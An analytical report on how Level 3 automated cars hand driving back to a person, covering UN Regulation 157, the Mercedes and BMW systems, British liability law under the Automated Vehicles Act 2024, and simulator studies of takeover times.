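Under paragraph 6.3.1.1, a driver counts as attentive if the car confirms at least one of three things: that her gaze is primarily on the road ahead, that she is looking at the rear-view mirrors, or that her head movement is "primarily directed towards the driving task". A driver who faces the windscreen while looking down at a phone on the steering wheel could therefore qualify by her head movement alone. A driver who looks only at a mirror also qualifies, even if she has not yet looked ahead.

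The paragraph sets no minimum time for any of these. The manufacturer must specify how the car confirms each criterion, or an "equally safe" alternative, and provide supporting evidence for the technical service to assess. An approved car may therefore be stricter than the text. But the text would allow a car to accept a brief look at the road, and does not require the driver to look both ahead and behind.

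The car also does not have to check whether the driver has understood what she sees. A driver who has dozed off may wake when the car brakes for its emergency stop, grab the wheel and stare straight ahead. Under paragraphs 6.2.5.2 and 6.3.1.1, she then counts as attentive, and the stop ends.

The more natural reading of Regulation 157 is that the button still deactivates the system during a transition demand, but the wording is ambiguous. Paragraph 6.2.5.2 states that during a transition demand the system shall "only" be deactivated by the means listed there, which do not include the button. However, paragraph 5.4.4.1 treats pressing the button as one way to respond to a transition demand, and paragraph 6.2.5 introduces its list as an addition to the button. This suggests that "only" limits the other inputs.

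The button must be hard to press by accident, for example by requiring a long press or a double press. The car must also ensure that the driver is in control of the steering when she presses it. This partly addresses the problem that the VENTURER investigators found near Bristol, where drivers accepted control before they began controlling the car. But the regulation allows manufacturers to meet this requirement by putting the button on the steering wheel, and pressing a button there is weak evidence that the driver is steering.

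Simply taking hold of the wheel probably attracts the strictest check because the check is meant to establish intention. A driver might rest her hand on the wheel without meaning to drive, so the car checks for a second sign that she does, whereas a double press already shows what she wants. Paragraph 6.3.1 supports this reading, because it uses the attentiveness criteria to set a steering threshold whose stated purpose is to prevent *unintentional* override.

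Paragraph 6.3.6 allows the car to reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input is about to cause a collision. If the commuter swerves towards a motorcycle she has not seen, the car may resist her steering. This protects her only while the system is on. If she has already turned it off with the button and steers into the motorcycle two seconds later, she has to rely on whatever emergency systems the car has.

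Those emergency systems stay on after takeover. However, paragraph 6.2.6 does not allow the car to switch automatically to a function that continuously steers or controls speed, such as ordinary lane centring. The car may provide some corrective steering that fades as the driver gets used to the task again. These rules are the Regulation's most direct help with two of the ways a driver can be miscalibrated. She does not have to wonder whether cruise control is still running, and her first steering movements may get some support.

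The signal that the driver is now driving is less helpful. Paragraph 6.4.2.3 allows the car to give this signal by switching off the light or message that was on before. The car must also make a sound, unless the system switches off after a takeover request that already included one. After such a request, the only signs that the system has stopped driving may be that the light or message disappears and the sound stops.

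### How much came from the insurers

Thatcham Research and the ABI claimed that Regulation 157 had adopted much of the insurers' input to UK agencies, but they did not cite a specific paragraph. The claim could mean that the Regulation resembles what the insurers wanted, or that it does so because of their input.

The driver must deliberately switch the system on. The car keeps driving until she acts, and makes a controlled stop if she does not respond. It also monitors her, records changes of control and interrupts its built-in entertainment. These features correspond to the main elements of request-and-confirm and to several of the insurers' other requirements.

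The Regulation differs from what the insurers wanted in important ways. They wanted a car that would never stop in a live lane, but paragraph 5.5.1 allows it to stop there if it cannot change lanes. Only systems that operate above 60 km/h have to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre. The Regulation does not adopt the insurers' ban on mobile phones, because it leaves driver behaviour to national rules. The insurers also wanted the car to monitor the driver's attentiveness throughout the journey, but until she acts on the controls, the Regulation requires it to check only that she is available.

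There is little evidence that the insurers caused the resemblance. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* lists consolidated drafts that Germany tabled in January 2019. OICA and CLEPA, the international bodies for carmakers and parts suppliers, tabled papers on definitions, manual control and driver-initiated transition demands. Their table of activation rules was already in its sixth version that January, eight months before the insurers published their twelve principles. The insurers' 2017 offer-and-confirm proposal came before all of these, so it could have influenced them.

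The insurers say they worked through UK agencies, so they might not appear in such a list even if they had been influential. The UK did submit papers, including a table of test procedures that GlobalAutoRegs lists for January 2020. "Much of which has been adopted" is therefore a fair description of the overlap. It is plausible but unproven that the insurers were responsible for that overlap, and the description does not apply to the offer, which the Regulation leaves out.

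### Drive Pilot from offer to emergency stop

Mercedes-Benz did build the offer into Drive Pilot, the Level 3 system it sold on the S-Class and the electric EQS. Drive Pilot is approved under Regulation 157 in Europe, and Mercedes also sold a version in the United States, where the Regulation does not apply. The steps below come from Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* (2024), the manual for the American version, so some details may differ in the European car.

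The American car could drive itself at up to 40 mph, in its own lane, on approved divided highways. Many things could prevent this, including darkness, rain, low temperatures, tunnels, construction sites, a pedestrian near the lane, a roof rack and a shortage of washer fluid. Very dark sunglasses could too, because the camera facing the driver had to detect her head and both eyes.

When everything is in order, the car makes the offer by lighting up lamps on two steering wheel buttons in white. The driver accepts by pressing one or both buttons, and lights on the wheel start to pulse turquoise. The car may then need a few seconds to adjust its speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver remains responsible until the turquoise lights become steady, which is when the car starts driving itself. The driver also confirms a message on the display with another button.

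The handover takes effect slightly later than in the simple exchange the insurers described, because the car still has to finish its checks after the driver presses the button. If the conditions are not met in time, the lights pulse red, a tone sounds and she has to continue driving. A driver who treats her button press as the handover will let go a few seconds too early, and the difference between a pulsing light and a steady one is a subtle cue to rely on to prevent this. A second press once the system is active at least gives her a reason to look at the display.

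While the car drives itself, the driver can watch videos or use office functions. The display shows the maximum distance to the next thing that will end automated driving, such as a tunnel, so she can see roughly how much time she has. This is close to what Avery and Knight wanted from a planned hand-back. As the car approaches that point, the lights turn yellow, and according to the manual, she should prepare by paying attention to the surroundings and traffic.

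The takeover request is shown in red. The car pulses the lights on the wheel, sounds an intermittent tone and displays a message to take full control. If the driver does not react, the tones come faster and the seat belt tensioner gives a physical warning. After at most ten seconds, in which the car covers almost 180 metres at 40 mph, it jolts the brakes briefly, switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a standstill. Once stopped, it applies the parking brake, unlocks the doors and, if possible, calls Mercedes's emergency centre.

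The manual tells the driver to look at the road and get her bearings, put her hands on the wheel, and then steer, brake, accelerate or press one of the two buttons. This order is sensible, but the manual then lists pressing a button as a separate alternative. The system requires the driver camera, but the manual describes no check that she has looked at the road before she presses. She can therefore confirm without having looked at the road or put her hands on the wheel, so her confirmation does not show that she is aware of the situation.

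She can also end automated driving without a request, by pressing a button or by using the wheel or pedals. Depending on how and how strongly she steers, brakes or accelerates, the system either switches off or issues a takeover request. According to the manual, she is responsible for driving again as soon as she does any of these things. On that wording, a light touch on the brake could make her responsible while the system is still on and issuing a takeover request. A regulator who wanted exactly one driver at every moment would have to resolve this overlap.

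Accidental inputs are a related risk. The American manual and the British-English manual that Mercedes-Benz publishes online both warn that moving the steering wheel unintentionally may switch the system off. Regulation 157 requires a threshold to guard against this, which makes unintended deactivation less likely but still possible.

The American car differs most from the Regulation in what it does after the driver presses the button. If she has preselected distance control and left steering assistance on, both activate, provided their own conditions are met. The car stops driving itself and instead steers and keeps its distance under her supervision. Paragraph 6.2.6 forbids this kind of automatic change. The car feels much the same as before, but she now has to watch the road, and the main signs of the change are a "DRIVE PILOT Off" message and the status symbols of the assistance systems.

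### BMW's system, and why both makers withdrew

In *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), BMW Group announced Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 option for the German market. It worked at up to 60 km/h and, unlike the American version of Drive Pilot, in the dark, but it shared many of that system's other restrictions. BMWBlog, an enthusiast news site, reported that it did not work in construction zones, in rain or when the temperature fell below about 3°C.

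By then Mercedes was working on a faster version. Drive Pilot later reached 95 km/h, though the company told Carscoops that this version was available only in Germany. Higher speed makes the same ten-second request harder for the driver, since the car covers about 264 metres in that time at 95 km/h and 167 metres at 60 km/h.

Both makers have since dropped Level 3 from their flagship cars. The trade news site electrive reported in *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026) that the revised S-Class, due in late January 2026, would come without Drive Pilot. According to a Mercedes blog cited in the article, the revised EQS, planned for October, was also expected to come without it. In June, Consumer Reports still listed Drive Pilot as not currently offered on the S-Class. BMW planned to remove its system with the 7 Series update of late April 2026, according to electrive's *Following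 Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026).

If both companies kept to these plans, a buyer ordering a new S-Class, EQS or 7 Series in December 2026 cannot get Level 3. InsideEVs found it unclear what would happen to existing Drive Pilot users in the United States, where the system cost $2,500 a year.

The reasons were mainly commercial. BMW's option cost €6,000 in Germany, while BMWBlog reported a price of €1,450 for the company's newer hands-free Level 2 system. BMW said demand for Level 3 was too low for it to be profitable. An option that let the car drive itself only in slow motorway traffic and good weather was hard to sell at €6,000, particularly since it also needed a laser scanner and other expensive sensors.

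Mercedes told WardsAuto, an industry publication, that it made the change in the United States because of the value to customers and the difficulty of certifying Level 3 state by state. Drive Pilot worked only in California and Nevada. None of these reports gives unsafe takeovers as a reason, so the withdrawal is not evidence that the handover failed.

Both companies turned to more capable Level 2 systems. Mercedes's replacement can drive on city streets as well as motorways. Under the European text on driver control assistance systems published by EUR-Lex, the driver always remains responsible for control, so there is legally no handover to confirm. But the driver still has to react when the car makes a mistake, and is not guaranteed ten seconds to do so.

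### What the records contain

These cars record handovers, but the records are not public. Paragraph 8.2.1 of the Regulation requires an entry whenever the driver activates the system, the system switches off or it issues a transition demand, along with the reason. Timestamps must be accurate to within a second. When several events share a timestamp, the record must preserve their order, which an insurer would need if a takeover and a crash came close together.

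The list of reasons for switching off covers the button, steering, accelerating and braking. It has no entry for a driver who takes hold of the wheel and passes the attentiveness test, although this is the only way of switching off that includes such a test. The minimum record also doesn't include where the driver was looking. An investigator could learn from it that she took over after, say, six seconds, but not whether she had checked a mirror.

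National law determines who can access the handover records. According to Mercedes's American manual, the additional record of handovers stays in the vehicle and is not sent to the manufacturer, but a workshop can read it at the owner's request. Authorities may also be able to demand it. Such records can help settle a particular claim, but nobody can combine them to find how often drivers miss a request, or how many of those who respond swerve or brake hard in the next few seconds.

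GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Supplements to the original text and the 01 series* (2026) describes an April 2026 proposal to widen reporting. Manufacturers would have to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car, which would then have 14 days to upload the information to a secure database. This would help regulators learn from serious failures, but a takeover in which the driver confirmed too soon and nothing went wrong would presumably not count as a critical incident.

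## British law on when the person becomes the driver again

The time at which a driver confirmed a takeover matters in court only if her legal position changed then. In 2018 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission sought views on a liability rule that would have this effect. They based it on the insurers' proposal for a confirmed handover, which they thought would provide "helpful clarity about who is driving at any given time". Under this rule, a user-in-charge would not be a driver in civil or criminal law while the automated system was engaged. Once she confirmed that she was taking over the controls, she would have all of a driver's responsibilities.

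The commissions could rely on a confirmation because they at first proposed the role of user-in-charge only for cars that could reach a minimal risk condition by themselves. The user-in-charge would mainly drive from a planned point, such as a motorway exit, or move the car after it had stopped. If she did not confirm, the car would stop safely, so the law needed no rule for that case.

The commissions compared her with someone supervising a learner, who must hold a licence but is not driving unless he takes control. In *Langman v Valentine* (1952), the court treated a supervisor as a driver because he had control of the car, with one hand on the steering wheel and the other on the handbrake. A rule based on confirmation would have relied on what the person had agreed to do, which is easier to record than control.

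### The wrong way down a one-way street

The commissions gave an example in which the simple rule would be unfair. An automated car turns the wrong way into a one-way street. The person takes over but cannot avoid a collision. If her responsibility began when she confirmed, she would be the driver at the moment of the crash, even though the car had created the danger and she may have had only a second or two to respond.

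They thought responsibility should stay with the automated system in such a case. The commissions called this extension of responsibility past the handover "blame time", a term they took from a 2017 paper by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a company that develops driving technology. An American draft law offered one way to decide how long it lasts. If a driver ended automated operation to mitigate a crash hazard that the system had caused, automated operation would legally continue until the hazard had passed. The commissions suggested a similar rule for Britain, under which the car would still count as driving itself if the person took control to reduce such a risk but failed to prevent the accident.

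This would have removed a reason for hesitating to help, but it relied on the legal fiction that the car was the driver while the person was steering. It is unclear whether a court could have judged her steering if she had swerved on to the pavement to avoid an oncoming van and hit a pedestrian.

In their third consultation paper, published in December 2020, the commissions proposed a defence instead. The person would become the driver but would not be guilty if, given what the system had done, a competent and careful driver could not have avoided the offence. They also gave a version of the example without a collision, in which anyone who takes over in that street immediately commits an offence by driving the wrong way.

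According to the 2022 final report of the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, 54 of the 71 people and organisations that answered agreed with the defence and three disagreed. But several respondents thought the test too strict. The Bar Council pointed out that even a competent and careful driver does not always drive equally well. The CertiCAV team at Connected Places Catapult described a driver who looks up from something else, sees that a collision is imminent, and grabs the controls. Her best effort may be worse than that of someone who had been driving all along, and punishing her for it would be unlikely to deter anyone.

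The commissions found this convincing and widened the defence. A court would compare her driving with the standard reasonably expected of a competent and careful driver in the circumstances, which could include her having only just looked up.

### What a transition demand must give her

The 2022 report also widened the range of cars that could have a user-in-charge. The commissions now accepted that a car's safety could depend partly on a person answering a transition demand. A substantial minority of consultees wanted to limit self-driving status to cars that could stop outside a live lane if nobody answered. The commissions thought this would hold cars to a higher standard than human drivers on motorways where every lane carries traffic, and might delay the technology for too long. They expected the car at least to make a controlled stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing.

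Under their recommendations, a car that relied on transition demands would have to meet three requirements:

- It must give clear signals to more than one of the senses. Hearing impairments affect about one person in six and do not stop people from driving, so the signals should include something that a person can feel when she is not looking at the dashboard.
- It must give the user-in-charge enough time to gain situational awareness before the period ends.
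- It must sufficiently reduce the risk of injury or damage if she fails to take over.

The second requirement linked the length of the request to what the driver needs to know, but the commissions could not specify how long that should be. They regarded the ten seconds in UN Regulation 157 as the minimum for lane keeping systems. In 2021 the Department for Transport published a review by Kinnear and colleagues at the transport research company TRL. The review found no single accepted takeover time, although ten seconds was adequate according to some earlier reviews. Bryan Reimer of MIT suggested basing the time on what the person may be doing, such as eating, texting or watching a film. Some consultees doubted that anyone could safely take over a moving car without much longer notice, while others wanted shorter periods when a vulnerable road user was at risk.

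The commissions left each manufacturer to justify its own takeover period to the authority that would authorise the car. The manufacturer would also have to disclose data on how likely users were to miss the demand. This is a sensible way to deal with missing evidence, but it checks only how much time the driver has. A car that allowed thirty seconds would still meet the requirement if the commuter spent twenty-eight of them finishing an email.

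Several respondents also asked for a clear "offer and confirm" process, but for a different reason from the one the commissions had given in 2018. They worried that the person might intervene unnecessarily or without enough thought. The commissions treated this as a matter for vehicle approval, and recommended safeguards against "unwitting" takeovers, such as checks on gaze and a minimum steering input. They also cited a draft United Nations resolution under which the system should keep driving until the person has intentionally taken control, and should then verify that she is exercising it. For liability, however, they recommended that she become the driver when she takes over or when the transition period ends, whichever comes first, so she could become the driver without doing anything.

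### Immunity under the 2024 Act

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* largely follows these recommendations. Its provisions on takeover do not mention confirmation. Section 7 gives every transition demand a time limit, the transition period. If a model must be able to issue such demands, the transport secretary must set requirements for it. As far as reasonably practicable, these must ensure that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities;
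- the period is long enough for her "to prepare to assume, and assume, control";
- the car keeps travelling safely and legally until the period ends;
- the car alerts her again when the period ends; and
- the car deals safely with the situation if she has not taken over.

The phrase "situational awareness" from the 2022 report is missing. Preparing to assume control could include looking around and working out what the traffic is doing, and a regulator may well read it that way, but it could also mean only putting down a coffee and reaching for the wheel.

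Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), deals with prosecution. Under section 46, a person is the user-in-charge only while the relevant feature is engaged and she is not controlling the car. Section 49 treats her as the driver for the purposes of other legislation, the reverse of what the commissions proposed in 2018. She therefore keeps duties such as insuring the car and making sure that children wear seat belts. Section 47 gives her immunity from offences that arise from the way the car is driven. This immunity does not cover her own condition, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk.

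| When the alleged offence happens | Can she be liable for the way the car is driven? | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The car is driving and has made no demand | No | 47(2) |
| A demand is open and she has not taken over | No | 47(2) |
| She has taken over | Yes, unless the offence results from something the car did earlier and not also from poor driving by her | 47(3) |
| The transition period has ended and she has not taken over | Yes, unless the car fails to deal with the situation as its authorisation requires | 48(1), 48(2) |

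Section 48 has other exceptions, for example where the user-in-charge has deliberately interfered with the car's equipment so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions. None of them covers a person who sees a danger and does nothing. In 2018 the commissions asked whether that should be a crime. They described a car edging through pedestrians towards a casualty lying on the ground, while bystanders shout at it to stop and the user-in-charge understands why. The argument for a duty to intervene is strong in that case, but a court might start judging her on what she should have known instead of what she knew, and she would then have to watch the road after all.

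Under the Act, a confirmation can still legally make the person the driver again, but this depends on the authorisation for each model. According to *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, an overview by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, each authorisation must specify how a feature is engaged and disengaged. If it specifies that a double press of a button disengages the feature, a double press also ends the person's status as user-in-charge. Another authorisation could require the person to press the button and look at the road. However, a person who steers hard may already be controlling the car, and would then lose that status whatever the authorisation specifies about buttons.

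This matters because the VENTURER investigators found a delay between accepting control and exercising it. Suppose the commuter's press disengages the feature and she takes two seconds to reach the wheel. During those two seconds she is not yet controlling the car, but she is no longer the user-in-charge because the feature is off. If the car drifts out of its lane then, her only protection is section 47(3), and she would have to argue that the drift resulted from something the car did before she pressed.

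### If she never confirms

Responsibility can therefore return to a person who never agreed to take it. If the commuter slept through the transition period and her car then stopped in the middle lane of the motorway, as its authorisation allowed, the commissions expected her to be liable for stopping unnecessarily in an active lane, and perhaps for careless or even dangerous driving. If the car instead parked safely and legally at the roadside, she would have committed no driving offence by failing to respond. Two people who slept through identical demands could therefore face different charges because one car had a better fallback.

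The commissions accepted this because they wanted the penalty to depend on the consequences, and failing to respond would matter less as cars became better at stopping safely. They also wanted a backup while stops were still imperfect, and thought the threat of prosecution would give people a reason to respond, though it can do this only for people who are able to respond.

*Criminal liability for vehicle use* describes limits on this liability. She loses her immunity only if the car issued the demand in accordance with its authorisation requirements, so a demand that broke the rules on perceptibility or duration would not count. Under section 48(2), she also keeps her immunity if the offence results from the car breaching the requirement to deal safely with her failure to take over. She may therefore be liable for a stop in lane that the authorisation allows, but not for something worse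 that it forbids, because the car has then broken its conditions and its maker is the obvious party to hold responsible.

Section 49(2) may narrow her liability further. It treats her as a driver who acted as she actually did, and does not attribute to her any behaviour of the car that she did not bring about. The commissions had written that she would be criminally liable for anything the vehicle did after the period ended. Under the Act, however, a prosecutor might have to show that the stop resulted from her failure to respond. A court could easily find that it did if she had ignored the alarm to finish a film.

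A driver who has had a stroke is harder to blame. The general law already provides a defence for a driver who has a medical emergency she could not have foreseen, but the commissions found it complex and uncertain. In England and Wales, the defence depends on whether the cause was external or internal to the body. A diabetic driver who loses control after taking insulin and not eating can plead automatism, because the insulin is an external cause, but one who loses control because he failed to take his insulin has to plead insanity. In Scotland, the binding cases limit automatism to external causes, which excludes a heart attack, although prosecutors often seem not to apply the distinction.

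The commissions recommended a specific defence in Scotland for people who cannot resume driving at the end of a transition period because of a sudden medical condition. For England and Wales, they preferred a reform covering all drivers. Part 2 of the Act contains neither, so a person who had a heart attack during a transition demand would have to rely on the existing law.

### If she confirms too early

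The Act gives more protection to a driver who uses the whole transition period than to one who responds at once. Suppose the period is ten seconds and the commuter presses the button after one second, before looking in her mirrors. If the press disengages the feature, she loses the remaining nine seconds of immunity. If she then changes lanes and hits a motorcycle, the collision results from her own driving, and section 47(3) does not protect her.

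Her lawyer might argue that the car did contribute, because it accepted her confirmation when its camera could detect that she was looking at a film. That could count as "something done by the vehicle". But the defence also fails if the offence results partly from driving below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances, and changing lanes without looking almost certainly falls below it. The regulator may be interested that the car made it easy to confirm too soon, but that would probably not prevent her conviction.

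Section 47(3) works much better for hazards the commuter inherits. In the one-way street, she would be protected for facing the wrong way and for a collision she could not reasonably have avoided. The commissions had recommended a defence for the period "immediately following a handover". The Act sets no such limit and makes protection depend on what caused the offence, so blame time has no fixed length. If the car missed a sign and was doing 70 mph in a 50 mph zone when she took over, she would at first be speeding because of the car's mistake. Once she had passed another sign that a careful driver would have noticed, the speed would be her responsibility.

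The same protection applies if she takes over without a request because she sees the car making a mistake. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers had told the commissions that it was crucial not to discourage people from correcting system errors. A driver who grabs the wheel to avoid a cyclist loses her immunity for what she does next, but a court has to judge her by what was reasonable in the circumstances.

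### The position in December 2026

These rules do not yet apply to any cars. Section 46 was not in force when the Act received Royal Assent in May 2024. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain*, a legal briefing from early 2026, noted that many of the Act's provisions were not yet in force. The government needs a statement of safety principles before it authorises cars, and the statement takes effect only if both Houses of Parliament approve it.

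The statement of safety principles is still a draft. The government announced in June that it would consult until September and lay the statement before Parliament in 2027 (*New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). By October the consultation had closed and the Department for Transport still had to analyse the responses, according to *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* by the trade association techUK. techUK expected the consultation on the rest of the framework around the turn of the year. The full framework is due by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of a minister's letter (*Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses*, 2026).

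None of the draft's ten safety principles, listed in National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), deals with returning the driving to a person. Under the closest one, a car should drive itself only within the limits it was designed for and should have strategies for when it might exceed them. The government will therefore have to set the length of a transition period, and any rules on how a driver must confirm, in the authorisation requirements, which it has not yet settled.

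British rules on marketing automated vehicles will take effect before rules on how those vehicles hand back the driving. The Department for Transport's *Protecting marketing terms for automated vehicles* (2026) announced regulations reserving eight terms, including "self-driving" and "driverless", for authorised or listed vehicles. The regulations come into force on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

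### What an insurer has to prove

Compensation depends on a different test from prosecution. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is directly liable for accidents that the car causes while driving itself. According to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's 2022 description of the law, a car is driving itself if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it. This definition does not mention a transition period. A car braking to a stop after an unanswered demand to take over could therefore still be driving itself for compensation purposes, even though the person inside has lost her immunity from prosecution.

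One policy must cover both the driver's liability and the insurer's liability for the car, so an injured pedestrian should not have to wait while two insurers argue about who was driving. That question still matters for any claim for the driver's own injuries, and for the insurer, which may try to recover what it paid from the manufacturer.

In the one-way street example, a court would have to decide whether the wrong turn caused a crash that happened after the handover. When the commissions first consulted on causation, most insurers wanted guidance so they could price the risk, while many lawyers preferred to leave the question to the courts. The commissions left it to the courts and recommended waiting for real cases. If the driver was partly at fault, the court can reduce her compensation.

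Insurers now rely mainly on the driver's account of an accident. A user-in-charge may have been looking at a screen when it happened, and she has less reason to help if the claim will not affect her no-claims bonus. The commissions therefore recommended that cars add their location to the timed entries that Regulation 157 already requires. The location matters because a car may not detect a light collision with a cyclist. If the cyclist claims two years later, the record can at least show whether the car was on that street and whether it was driving itself.

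The record also has to last long enough to be used in a claim. People normally have three years to bring one, but the Regulation requires space for only about six months of entries. The commissions recommended keeping the data for 39 months, which allows three extra months for claims made at the last minute. At about 5,000 entries a year, this is some 16,000 lines of text per car. For an injured child, the three years begin only at adulthood, so some of these records would be gone before they were needed.

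Insurers feared that manufacturers, who hold the data, would share it only with their own insurance partners. Manufacturers feared that insurers would search it for evidence to use against them in product liability claims. The commissions recommended a legal duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims fairly and accurately. In September 2026, Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* still listed access to data among the most significant issues for the next consultation. Two lawyers, Clinch and Chamberlayne, pointed out in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport* that the draft safety principles do not expressly address data collection.

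Even a complete log would settle only the simpler disputes. Suppose it shows that the feature switched off two seconds after a transition demand, when the commuter took over, and that she crashed seven seconds later. It would not show whether the car was already drifting towards the next lane when she took over, or whether she steered it there. To apply section 47(3), a court would need the speed, steering, braking and lane position before and after the handover. In this case, the 30 seconds of data that the insurers asked for in 2024 would include 23 seconds of automated driving, which is probably enough, but would miss any wrong turn the car had made a minute earlier.

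If the police prosecute her, she needs the same evidence. Under section 51 of *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, a person who claims immunity must prove that she was the user-in-charge at the relevant time, and normally also that the transition period had not run out. The commissions recommended a duty to disclose data to insurers, so she would have to get the data from her insurer or in some other way.

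## Experiments on how long drivers take to resume driving

The government still has to set the length of a British transition period, and experiments that time drivers as they take over are the natural evidence to use. In most of them, the car asks the driver to take over a few seconds before it would reach a stranded vehicle or a closed lane, so the driver has to hurry. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied more ordinary takeovers, such as one before a planned motorway exit, by letting drivers take as long as they liked. Their study is probably the closest anyone has come to testing a takeover in which the car waits until the driver confirms.

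### Taking over with no deadline

Eriksson's doctoral thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), describes the method in detail. Twenty-six drivers aged 20 to 52 sat in a stationary Jaguar in front of projected scenery and travelled along a simulated three-lane motorway at 70 mph. Each driver completed one drive manually, one in which the car drove while they watched the road, and one in which it drove while they read *National Geographic*.

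Every 30 to 45 seconds in the automated drives, an icon appeared on the instrument panel and a computer-generated voice announced either "please resume control" or "automation available". This allowed about twelve takeovers and twelve activations per drive. Eriksson told the drivers to follow these prompts, but only when they felt safe doing so. If they waited to take over, the car continued to drive itself.

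| Handover | Median | Spread of the middle half | Fastest | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover after watching the road | 4.56 s | 1.63 s | 1.97 s | 25.75 s |
| Takeover after reading | 6.06 s | 2.39 s | 3.18 s | 20.99 s |
| Activation, watching drive | 4.20 s | 1.96 s | 2.82 s | 23.88 s |
| Activation, reading drive | 4.41 s | 1.80 s | 2.93 s | 23.22 s |

Reading added about 1.5 seconds to the typical takeover. Drivers must have spent some of that time putting the magazine down. Eriksson suggests that they may also have waited until they had shifted their attention from reading to driving, which is what a designer of request-and-confirm would hope for.

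Drivers may have spent most of the 4.56 seconds hearing the message, deciding to comply and finding the button. Drivers who had been watching the road took only about a third of a second longer to take over than to activate the system, even though a driver activating the system has no awareness to rebuild, because she has been driving all along. The comparison is imperfect, since pressing a button while driving at 70 mph takes some care, but it is a reason not to treat the whole interval as time spent studying the traffic.

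The slowest driver to take over, at 25.75 seconds, was supposed to be watching the road. The driver may have been waiting for a quieter moment or may not have noticed the request, and the times alone don't show which.

Even without a deadline, drivers felt more pressed for time when they had been reading. Their median rating of time pressure rose from 3 to 8.5, and no other part of the workload questionnaire differed significantly. Eriksson suggests that drivers may not have known how long the car could keep driving itself, or that they may have found it tiring to keep picking up and putting down the magazine. If the first explanation is right, a car that will wait should make this clear, because a driver who thinks time is running out may confirm before she is ready.

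### What the clock measured

The study timed drivers from when the request appeared until they pressed a button on a tablet in the centre console, which was the only way to switch the automation off. It therefore measured how long they took to confirm, which makes it unusually relevant to the insurers' proposal. But this time does not show when drivers first moved the wheel or pedals, or how much they knew about the situation when they pressed the button.

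Other researchers use a later endpoint for takeover time. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review of 100 articles, measure it from the request to the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect this input when the driver turns the wheel more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. Liang and colleagues distinguish takeover time from "motor readiness", which a driver reaches when she puts her hands back on the wheel or presses a button to activate manual driving.

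They cite two studies in which the time to reach motor readiness hardly varied between takeover situations, perhaps because reaching for the controls is largely a reflex. If so, a driver facing a blocked lane and a driver facing an empty one will grab the wheel about equally fast, and their speed is little evidence of whether either has understood what is ahead. Eriksson's drivers were under no such urgency, so they probably pressed the button more deliberately. But at this stage he recorded only response times and workload, and did not measure where the drivers looked or test what they knew about the traffic.

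Eriksson later analysed how the drivers drove for the first 20 seconds after each takeover. Their position in the lane was close to what it had been in manual driving, whether they had been watching or reading. Lane position after reading differed from that after watching by only two or three centimetres, and the difference was not significant. This is encouraging, but the test was more likely to miss small differences because Eriksson divided the 20 seconds into 60 intervals and lowered the significance threshold to avoid false positives across 60 comparisons.

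However, the drivers' steering varied significantly more than in manual driving throughout the 20 seconds, so they were working harder to follow the same path. They may have been out of practice after even a short break, or testing how the car responded.

Eriksson's results support the claim that drivers who choose when to take over can steer adequately afterwards, but the experiment did not test whether they chose that moment well. Although the simulated motorway had other traffic, no takeover led to a hazard that the driver had to notice and avoid. A driver can hold her lane well without knowing that a motorcycle is beside her. *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers’ lane changing* also notes that there is little research on the quality of takeovers that drivers start themselves when nothing is urgent.

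### How long control takes to settle

In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) studied what happens after the car stops driving itself. They used a moving simulator at the University of Leeds and a simulated motorway 88 kilometres long, with a speed limit of 70 mph. Forty-six people completed the study, all with more than ten years' driving experience. The paper reports results for 37 of them, but it also lists 12 as having missing data, which would leave 34.

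In one drive of the Leeds experiment, the automation switched off every six minutes. In another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds. The driver then had to drive for a minute before the automation returned. Drivers did not confirm the handover, and Eriksson points out that they received no takeover request beforehand. A request-and-confirm system, by contrast, keeps driving while the driver is looking away.

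For about the first ten seconds after the automation switched off, drivers made few steering corrections. Over the next 10 to 15 seconds they made many more, and the car's position in the lane became much more variable. Both measures levelled off 35 to 40 seconds after the switch-off, whether the automation had switched off on schedule or because the driver had looked away.

Merat and colleagues interpret the first ten seconds as the time drivers took to resume control. But the car's position varied least in this period, and a car that nobody was steering would be expected to wander on the road's gentle bends. The paper does not explain what kept the car steady. The later burst of corrections is easier to interpret because it resembles a driver steering too much and then correcting.

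The cause of the switch-off affected where drivers looked. After a scheduled switch-off, they looked fairly steadily at the road ahead. When the automation switched off because they had looked away, they needed 15 to 20 seconds to bring their attention back to the centre of the road, and it then drifted again until about 40 seconds had passed. They also made fewer fine steering corrections. Merat and colleagues concluded that people take over better when they expect to. The lane-position results are consistent with this, but the difference between the two drives was not significant.

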